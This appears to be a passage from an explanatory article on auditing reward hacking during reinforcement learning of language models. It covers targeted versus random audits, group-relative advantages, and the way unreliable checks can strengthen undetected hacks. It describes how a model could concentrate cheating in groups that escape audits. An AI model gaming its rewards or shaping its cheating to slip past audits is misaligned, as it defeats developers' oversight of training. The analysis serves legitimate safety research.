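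The method did not transfer well to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues had to modify it because the original made the model collapse within one step. Their version ended with 65% hacks, or 15% without the removal step, but these were single runs. Even so, the method's success on the digit task may owe a lot to there being one obvious way to cheat on that task.

### When the model influences the audit rule

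The targeted rule lacks the independence that made random audits attractive, because a group's chance of an audit depends on how many of its answers pass, and the model affects that number. If the model cheats successfully in 15 of 16 answers, the group is among the last in line for an audit.

Group-relative scoring limits the reward for this, because each of those 15 hacks has an advantage of only 0.25, compared with 3.75 for a single hack among 15 failures. Cheating can still spread to groups with many passes if the audits do not suppress it quickly enough. In the runs that treated caught hacks as ordinary failures, groups with at least 12 passes contained about half of the hacks at first and more than 80% later. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes then left a hack rate of 46%, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups.

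Starting early also seems to matter. With a budget of 20%, the targeted rule nearly eliminated hacks in two LeetCode runs that started from step 80, but left 31% in a single run that started from step 120. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model that knew the rule would deliberately cheat more consistently on the problems where it cheats at all. They also did not test whether hacks return after the 40 steps or whether their results hold for larger models.

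The targeted rule is a poor way to measure cheating, too, because groups with many passes may have no chance of an audit.

A possible compromise comes from one of Li and colleagues' runs, which used the group correction but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit, with a minimum of 10%. In Countdown-Code, the hack rate was 0.3%, and accuracy on held-out problems was within 1.2 points of the targeted rule's. Because every group could be drawn, the expected update still matched that of a full audit. It would also match if the model moved its cheating into groups with many passes, although the corrections would be noisier. The researchers chose the probabilities using 5,250 additional checks, more than three times the 1,498 they used in training, so the training figure understates how much checking the method required.

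### What happens when the reliable check is wrong

All these training results assume a verdict that the model cannot corrupt. Li and colleagues treat the reliable check's verdicts as correct and unaffected by the model. Moya and colleagues' audits always reveal the true answer, but their proof about the limits of the cheap check does not need this assumption because it involves no audits. The estimates by Sakib and co-authors concern stored attempts, so no model could adapt to the full tests.

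Unreliable audits weaken the correction even if the groups to audit are chosen perfectly at random. Suppose all the hacks in a group use the same trick, the developer audits each group with probability p, and an audit recognizes the trick with probability t. If a hack's advantage without audits is A, its expected advantage with them is (1 − 2pt) × A. When t is one half, auditing every group cancels the push towards cheating but doesn't reverse it.

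Audits can make the problem worse if the check detects some hacks but not others. In a group of 16 with four hacks and 12 failures, each hack has an advantage of 1.68 without an audit. If one of the hacks passes both checks, an audit with the reflected reward gives the three caught hacks an advantage of −1.75 and the undetected one an advantage of 2.25. Penalizing the three caught hacks therefore makes training reinforce the undetected one more strongly than it would without an audit.
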